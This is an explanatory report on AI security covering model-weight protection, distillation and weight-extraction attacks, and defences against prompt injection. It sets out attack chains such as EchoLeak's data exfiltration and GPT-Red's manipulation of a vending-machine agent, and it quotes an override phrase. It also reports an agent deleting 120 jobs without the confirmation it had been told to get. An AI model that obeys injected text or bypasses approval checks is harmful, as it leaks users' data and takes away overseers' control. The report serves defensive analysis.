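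The developer still needs to sign the weights, publish their hashes and protect the account that hosts them, because an attacker who takes over that account could replace the model for every new user.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, much of its other property is still secret. This may include licensed training data, contractors' work, customer records, stronger unreleased models and unpublished methods, although the published weights reveal some of the techniques behind them. If the unreleased models share a cluster or administrator accounts with the published one, relaxing the published model's controls can expose them. The developer should therefore move the published model to separate machines before relaxing its controls.

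## Limiting what outsiders can extract through a model's interface

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a competitor can pay for access to the model and use its answers to train their own. Egress limits don't help here, because the developer means to send those answers to customers.

### How answers become training data

Distillation starts with a large set of prompts, written by people or generated by a program. An operator sends each prompt to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answer. A training program then adjusts the weaker model, called the student, to make those answers more probable, as pretraining does with web text. The student's weights remain different from the teacher's, but it learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of prompts in the set.

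Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer, usually make better training data than answers alone. If the answer to a problem is a single number, a model trained on it has only a token or two to learn from. An 800-token trace also contains the choice of method, the intermediate results and the corrected mistakes. Leading providers therefore hide the full traces and show customers a summary.

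Outsiders can also use a model to grade the answers of a model they are training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, which let it serve as the reward model in another company's reinforcement learning.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer skills with little loss of performance.

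### Recovering weights through queries

Besides copying a model's behaviour through distillation, attackers can use queries to work out its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) reports the best-known result, the recovery of the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20.

The final layer turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

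z = W × h

W is the layer's table of weights, with one row for each token and d columns, so every list of scores z is a weighted sum of the same d columns. Someone who collects more than d such lists can find d by counting the independent directions among them, and can then reconstruct W up to an unknown linear transformation. The interface returned only the probabilities of the top few tokens, not all the scores, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore bring each token to the top in turn and calculate its original score.

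OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack reached only one layer. In a model with 1.05 trillion weights, 16,384 internal numbers and an assumed vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that layer would hold 3.3 billion weights, or 0.3 percent of the total. Nobody appears to have extended the method to an entire large language model, so stealing the weights file remains the realistic way to get exact weights.

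### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replacing those that Anthropic banned.

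Later reports gave larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) described a letter to US senators alleging nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic's September report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The two counts overlap in time, so they can't simply be added. Anthropic also attributed 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, 80 times its February figure for the company.

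On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US agencies for signals intelligence, federal investigations and civilian cyber defence) issued a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

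The public evidence is mostly descriptive. Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Exame reports that the accounts in the Alibaba case all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning.

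These details are specific enough for the accused companies to contest, but outsiders would need the request logs to check them. The advisory adds some weight because the agencies have their own sources, though they may have relied partly on what the American companies told them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the requests were disguised.

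The evidence for a further accusation in October is weaker. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that the report rests largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical records support it.

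Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models.

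### Why a limit on each account may not stop a campaign

Anthropic's February figures of 16,000,000 exchanges and 24,000 accounts average about 667 exchanges per account. Other cases vary widely. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* (2026) reports that the campaign in the senators' letter ran from 22 April to 5 June. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for two days in July.

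| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average each | Average each per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,143 | 469 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average account in Alibaba's spring campaign. A programmer with a coding agent can reach 100 in an hour, because each step the agent takes may be a separate exchange. The limit would have hampered the later campaign, but the operators could have responded by opening more accounts. The number they need is:

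A = Q ÷ (r × d)

The number of accounts outsiders need is the total number of exchanges they want divided by the number each account can make under its daily limit in the time available. To collect 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, they would need 6,400 accounts at a limit of 100 exchanges a day, or 64,000 at a limit of ten. The limit matters only if accounts are hard to get. At an assumed $5 per account, 64,000 accounts would cost $320,000, but at $100 each they would cost $6.4 million.

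Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. These customers are also the least likely to have company records and a credit history, and some researchers have good reasons to test a product without telling its maker who they are. Proxy services also weaken the checks, because the person the provider verifies may not be the one sending the prompts. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making AI products easy to use.

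### Looking for coordinated use

Distillation prompts look harmless one at a time, like the steps of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of accounts indicate distillation. Shared payment methods and matching timing can link the accounts.

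OpenAI's July case shows that this approach is effective but slow. Hindustan Times reports that the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on the 24th. OpenAI followed the connections to a network of more than 15,000 users and had shut it down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a significant part of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot.

Anthropic claimed much better results in October. It said that a new classifier, restrictions on moving reasoning data between accounts, and penalties for persistent abusers had cut the amount of data distillers took by about 90 to 99 percent. It also said it had banned many accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The Straits Times reported that the classifier's false-positive rate was under 0.1 percent.

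A false positive rate of 0.1 percent is low, but honest users greatly outnumber distillers. Suppose the rate applies to each request and the classifier catches 95 percent of distillers' requests. If honest customers send 100 million requests a day and distillers send 1 million, the classifier would block 100,000 honest requests and 950,000 distillation requests, so about a tenth of the blocked requests would be honest. If distillers then mostly gave up and sent only 10,000 requests a day, that share would rise to 91 percent. A provider therefore has to keep improving the classifier's precision after attacks subside, or make the classifier less strict.

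Users who send many similar prompts, such as academics running benchmarks and companies comparing models before they buy, are the most likely to be blocked wrongly. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists billing for blocked queries among Anthropic's penalties, which would be especially unfair to users blocked by mistake. An appeals process and advance registration of large studies would reduce the harm. Monitoring also requires the provider to compare customers' requests across accounts, which somewhat reduces their privacy. Anthropic bears a cost too, since it says it turned away significant revenue.

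Some collection of a model's outputs is much harder to spot. According to Exame, Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Because real customers asked these questions, they are as varied as ordinary use. Martindale points to another route, buying conversations that third parties have already had with a model. The provider can't prevent those sales by monitoring its interface.

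Blocking distillers at one company may move them to another. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. Providers have started sharing the technical signs of distillation campaigns. This helps, but a mistake in the shared data could get an honest customer banned by several companies at once.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning gives distillers less to copy, but it also prevents programmers from seeing where the model misunderstood a task and outside researchers from checking whether the written steps match the model's behaviour. Summaries of the reasoning help the programmers more than the researchers.

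Hiding a model's reasoning is also technically difficult. During a long task the model needs its earlier reasoning, so the service has to carry it from one request to the next without letting the customer read it. When a conversation grows too long, a process called compaction condenses it. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction that let them move reasoning traces between models. A less protected model might then reveal what a better protected one had written.

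OpenAI's November safeguards restrict transfers of this kind. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that the interface ties the hidden reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning, and OpenAI also limits its reuse across sessions and organisations. It is unclear whether OpenAI made these changes because of Xint's report. The changes may inconvenience developers whose programs edit old messages or switch models partway through a task, since the model then has to redo some of its reasoning.

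OpenAI also trained the new models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and added classifiers that check prompts and answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. Their average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the success rate of attacks on reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, and that the test used six attacking models.

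An attacker would choose whichever method works best. To collect 100,000 traces, the number of attempts needed on average is:

- **Before:** 100,000 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 185,000
- **After:** 100,000 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 11.1 million

The improvement is therefore about 60-fold rather than the 270-fold that the drop from 54.0 to 0.2 percent suggests. It is still large, and OpenAI would have many more chances to notice the attack. But OpenAI tested its own product, and an average over several attackers can hide one that does much better than the rest. A test by outsiders who had not seen the defences would be stronger evidence.

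### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI also studied what a thief gains from exact reasoning traces. It trained two copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what a customer normally sees: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use.

After this first round, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning. OKDiario reports that afterward, the student with the exact traces did better only when both used the most computing tested for answering, and the other student did better with less. News accounts of the study give no figure for how much cyber ability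 transferred.

OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive skills. That conclusion is reasonable for well-funded users, who can afford the most computing. The mixed result suggests, though, that a rival can learn a good deal from what every customer sees. Developers distilling a model can also ask it to write new reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the steps that led to them.

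### Altering the answers

A provider can instead make its answers less useful for training other models, for example by shortening explanations, withholding token probabilities, or sending weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it is developing such safeguards that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. That will be difficult because explanations that help people learn are usually good training data too.

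Secretly changing a model's answers can also harm honest users. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic at first hid the anti-distillation safeguards in its Fable 5 model and made them visible only after developers protested. A developer who unknowingly receives a weaker answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own program, and a researcher may publish a benchmark score that is too low. Honest users who receive an open refusal at least know what happened, although distillers learn it too.

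According to the threat-monitoring site OffSeq, the September advisory also recommends differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a model's outputs. This limits what anyone can learn about a single training record, but a distiller wants general skills that don't depend on any one record. Adding enough noise to hide those skills would probably ruin the product.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

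Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, treated distillation as theft. Fortune (2026) presented accusations made in February as a dispute over the boundary between theft and standard industry practice. Whether a campaign counts as theft or standard practice depends on which part of it one considers.

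Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and IBTimes UK describes the allegations as mainly about such agreements, with nothing yet established in court. An operator who uses false identities or stolen payment details could be committing fraud, regardless of how the answers are used afterwards.

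The use of ordinary answers is harder to call theft, because the provider sold those answers and still has its model. Punto Informatico notes that Alibaba obtained no weights, source code or training data. AI companies have also trained their own models on text whose authors never gave permission, which weakens their claim that learning from someone's output is wrong in itself. The argument for theft is stronger when a distiller defeats a safeguard to get reasoning the provider kept hidden, which looks more like taking a trade secret than studying a competitor's product.

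Ownership may be a secondary matter for governments. Just Security argues that they should act to keep extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai extracted cyber abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. If the claim is true, the harm would be the same even if no contract had forbidden the extraction. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American plan announced in April would worry China's laboratories.

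### How far distillation explains rivals' progress

The September advisory makes the strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on distillation "in significant part", and uses this to argue that US export controls on chips are working better than they seem. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its estimate needs independent support. Kratsios limited one of his claims, writing that distilled models appear comparable "on select benchmarks", as ASIS International reports.

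Distillation is cheap, but a model's outputs alone are not enough to build a leading model. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges reported in February contain 32 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for output from Anthropic's Fable, they would cost $1.6 million. The student model also needs pretraining first, and its makers need engineers and thousands of processors.

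The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to about 300 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining but a lot for fine-tuning. Similar answers from two models are also weak evidence, because model outputs are common on the web and enter training data by accident. A convincing measurement would compare two copies of the same student model, one trained with the teacher's outputs and one without, and only the accused companies could make this comparison with their own models.

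The new safeguards may provide a rougher test of how much these companies rely on distillation. If distillation is the core of their strategy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have cut off most of the supply of outputs, the companies should fall further behind over the next year. If the companies keep pace, either they found another source of outputs or their own research mattered more than the agencies believed.

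## Protecting deployed agents from instructions hidden in what they read

Unlike someone distilling a model, a prompt injection attacker doesn't need an account that the provider could ban. The attacker puts text in an email, web page or file and waits for it to be read by someone else's agent, which has that person's permissions. The hidden instruction can take effect once the agent has read it, whereas a malicious package usually does nothing until an agent installs it.

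### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks the same. Suppose a website finds a customer by pasting whatever a visitor types as a name between quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the database's language. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value, never as part of the command.

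In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. An agent's input is one sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. A developer can label the email and train the model to ignore commands in the labelled text, but the labels are only more tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them.

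In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. A database processes a command differently from a name, but the model processes the recruiter's request and the applicant's hidden line in the same way.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do, and to consider not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

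This is why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction. The argument doesn't establish how often such instructions succeed, and developers have greatly reduced that rate. It also doesn't apply to the ordinary software around the model, which can block an action regardless of what the model writes.

### EchoLeak, from an email to stolen data

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. It could not send email. The attacker needed only an employee's address, and the attack went as follows:

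1. The attacker sends an email that reads like a routine request to a person to compile confidential project files. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions doesn't flag it. The email also asks the reader not to mention it, "for compliance".
2. Later the employee asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email together with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removes links in the usual format, but the attacker has asked for another format, which lists the address separately at the end.
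4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's app tries to load it without waiting for a click.
5. The app loads images only from approved domains. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches whatever address it receives. The stolen details arrive in the log of the attacker's server.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before public disclosure in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so the only known data loss was in the researchers' demonstration.

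Microsoft had a defence at almost every step, and each one blocked the obvious version of the attack but missed a variant. Willison (2025) calls the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Copilot couldn't send messages, but loading an image was enough to leak data. A list of the ways an agent can send data out therefore has to include links, images and previews.

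### A vending machine that sold at the attacker's price

An attacker can do more with an agent that can change records and spend money than with Copilot, which could only read and answer. OpenAI showed this in July 2026 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a test against a real vending machine that Andon Labs runs with an autonomous agent. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new $100 item for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are now in testing.

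This was a developer's test, not a crime, but it shows a kind of harm that the trifecta leaves out. The attacker didn't need to take any private data out of the machine. An operator that pays $100 for an item and sells it for 50 cents loses $99.50, and 20 such orders would cost it $1,990.

The machine enforced a minimum price of fifty cents, but that was far too low to be useful. A rule that no item may sell below its purchase price would have prevented most of the loss. A program could also have checked whether the person asking to cancel an order had placed it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends this kind of check for every tool call. Neither safeguard requires the model to recognise an attack.

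### One attempt and many attempts

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, P is 9.6 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99.3 percent after 500.

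Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that one agent in ten obeys a hidden instruction 10 percent of the time and the other nine never do. The average rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is only about 10 percent, because nine in ten agents resist every attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, but the failures may also alert the security team, which could stop the attacker before 100 attempts.

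Published results show how far off the formula can be. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newer models from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
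|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, but the measured figures are still far above those for one attempt. An attacker can also target many people's agents at once with a single attempt on each. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned web page and 0.2 percent of them follow its hidden instructions, the attacker gains control of about 20.

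### The latest results

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built its 2026 benchmark with the UK's AISI, its US counterpart and several developers. Contest participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked across many models. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 5.5 percent against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. The smallest GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, at 30.4 and 43.9 percent. Anthropic ran these tests itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude.

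Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in three kinds of work against attackers who refined their methods. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
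| Browsing the web | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The second row shows how an average can mislead. A rate of 0.54 percent over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time. A company that used the agent in a similar way would face a much higher risk than the average.

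The browsing result is impressive, but it doesn't prove immunity. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would only give 95 percent confidence that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed in fewer than about 2.3 percent of such situations. Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real conditions because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. But the attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models, so one that trained against Opus 5 might do better.

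Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct injection and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection. The indirect figure matters more for agents because indirect injection arrives in the material they read. The corresponding failure rate of 2.87 percent isn't comparable with the Gray Swan figures, which come from a different test.

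There is less outside testing of the newest models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 models from five companies, using both single prompts and conversations averaging about five prompts. The attack success rate was higher in conversations than with single prompts, rising from 3.6 to 16.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.7 to 24.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Cisco seems to have sent its prompts directly to the models, so its attacker could read each refusal and try again. Someone who hides text in an email usually sees no reply. The study is therefore better evidence that persistence helps attackers than it is for any estimate of the risk to an email agent.

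### Training the model to resist

Developers train models on attacks to teach them to continue with the user's task. OpenAI automated this with GPT-Red, which it trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could earn its reward by ignoring everything it read, which would make it useless. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which become training material.

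OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection. According to IT Brief UK, one family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Training adds no burden for users when they use the model, and it protects every product built on it. But a rate just under 10 percent is still high for a known attack, and Sol's 20.0 percent on the Gray Swan benchmark shows that progress on one test may not carry over to another.

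GPT-Red also casts doubt on tests that rely on attacks written by people. In OpenAI's replication of an earlier contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) adds that the company's latest models already reach the ceiling of commonly used tests, so developers need stronger attackers to tell whether a new model is better.

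### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter examines text before the agent acts on it and removes or flags anything that looks like an instruction. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Classifiers work better, but their quality varies. Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser tests of Opus 4.5. The first safeguards barely lowered the attacker's success rate, from 8.0 percent for the model alone to 7.6 percent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

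The zero in the browsing test came from combining two filters, which Anthropic calls auto mode. An attack has to get past both the first, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, and the second, which blocks dangerous tool calls. It is hard to be sure that the filters fail independently, as Anthropic says they do, because an email phrased as an ordinary business request might look harmless to the first and lead to an ordinary-looking action that the second permits.

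Filters also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose an agent reads 200 items a day, the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them, and one item in 10,000 is hostile. On average, the user sees one false alarm a day and one real attack every 50 days. After a few weeks, many people will dismiss the warnings without reading them.

### Asking a person first

TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. This list is short enough that people might still read the approval requests.

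The software that controls the tool has to enforce the approval requirement. In one of Anthropic's test sessions, which involved no attacker, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs. If the delete command had required a confirmation code that only the user could issue, the model could not have deleted the jobs without that code, however it interpreted the earlier request.

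When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the request should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, taken directly from the tool call. If the agent writes the request itself, a hijacked agent can describe a theft as a routine update.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Training, filters and careful prompting often protect agents much less well against attackers who adapt to them than the papers introducing them suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who tailored their methods to each one. The attackers wrote an injection, scored the result, used the score to write a better one, and repeated. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers had tested mainly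 against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and sometimes access to the model's internals, which a real attacker may lack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack that needs much less computing power and only a small number of queries. One of the defences was PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, PIGuard had blocked every attack on the fixed list, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0 percent of the time. Some defences still gave real protection, especially those that restrict the whole system and don't depend on recognising hostile text.

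A developer can ignore a near-zero attack success rate if the test used a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer tests use adaptive attackers, which makes the recent improvement more credible, but the companies still choose the attackers.

### Taking the decision away from the model that reads

The remaining approach is to accept that the agent will sometimes obey a hidden instruction and deny it the privileges needed to carry the instruction out. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger can't open a company's files, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

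Progent, an open-source program, applies a related idea to individual tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an "out-of-band" defence because the check takes place outside the agent's model. Here is how such a system would handle a request to find the time of Thursday's meeting and email it to Maria:

1. A language model turns the user's request into rules before the agent opens any email. The agent may search the inbox, and it may send a message to Maria's address.
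2. The agent searches the inbox and reads several emails. One contains a hidden instruction to forward all contracts to an outside address.
3. Suppose the agent obeys and issues a command to send the contracts.
4. An ordinary program compares the command with the rules. The address isn't Maria's, so the program refuses, however persuasive the email was.
5. If a task really does need something the rules forbid, the rule-writing model can propose a change, and the user decides whether to accept it.

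The rule-writing model is the weak point because everything else follows fixed logic. An attacker who can influence a rule change can get a forbidden action allowed. The Progent paper reports that attacks on this part of its own system succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent of the time when a simulated careless user approved every change.

The rules also can't stop an attack that stays within them. A hidden instruction could make the agent send Maria the wrong time or add a confidential paragraph to the message. The harm from leaking the paragraph is limited to what Maria might do with it, which is much better than sending the contracts to a stranger.

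Under this design, some legitimate tasks fail because the rules are too narrow. The Progent paper reports that agents remained useful, but a company needs to measure the loss on its own work, which it can do by running the same harmless tasks with and without the rules. If the agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without them and 74 with them, the number of completed tasks has fallen by 7.5 percent. The loss is likely to be greatest on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever the client asks in her last email", since nobody can write the rules for them in advance.

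### Choosing permissions for an email agent

Suppose a sales manager receives 60 emails a day, 40 from colleagues and 20 from outside, and wants an agent to handle them. The agent would send about 15 messages a day. The manager takes a minute to handle an email without the agent and 20 seconds to check a draft, and works 250 days a year at a cost of $50 an hour. All of these numbers are assumptions.

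| What the agent may do | What the manager gives up | Cost a year | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything and send freely | Nothing | $0 | One hostile email can leak the whole mailbox |
| Read everything, but only draft | Checks 15 drafts a day | 21 hours, $1,040 | A misleading summary, or a secret in a draft that the manager approves carelessly |
| Read only colleagues' email and send freely | Handles 20 outside emails a day | 83 hours, $4,170 | An attack through a colleague's hacked account or a forwarded message |
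| Answer outside email from public information only | Handles 40 internal emails a day | 167 hours, $8,330 | False promises or bad prices, as with the vending machine |

The first choice costs nothing unless there is a leak. If 100 hostile emails arrive in a year, each has an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, and a leak costs $50,000, the chance of a leak is 18 percent and the expected loss is about $9,000. Checking every draft costs less than the expected loss unless the manager receives fewer than about ten hostile emails a year.

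A cheaper arrangement changes the agent's permissions during each task. The agent can send messages freely as long as it has read only internal email. Once it opens something from outside, the software requires approval for every message it sends until the task ends. If six of the 15 daily messages need approval, the manager spends two minutes a day on them, which costs about $420 a year. The software has to apply the same rule to forwarded messages, calendar invitations and attachments from outside. It also has to track any notes the agent saves, because the agent could otherwise save an instruction hidden in Monday's email and read it on Tuesday as a trusted note.

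If the agent can read both private data and outside email, its app also has to show the full address of every link and stop loading images from web addresses in the agent's answers. Otherwise, even an agent that can only write drafts could leak data the way Copilot did. The manager would lose little besides a few logos.

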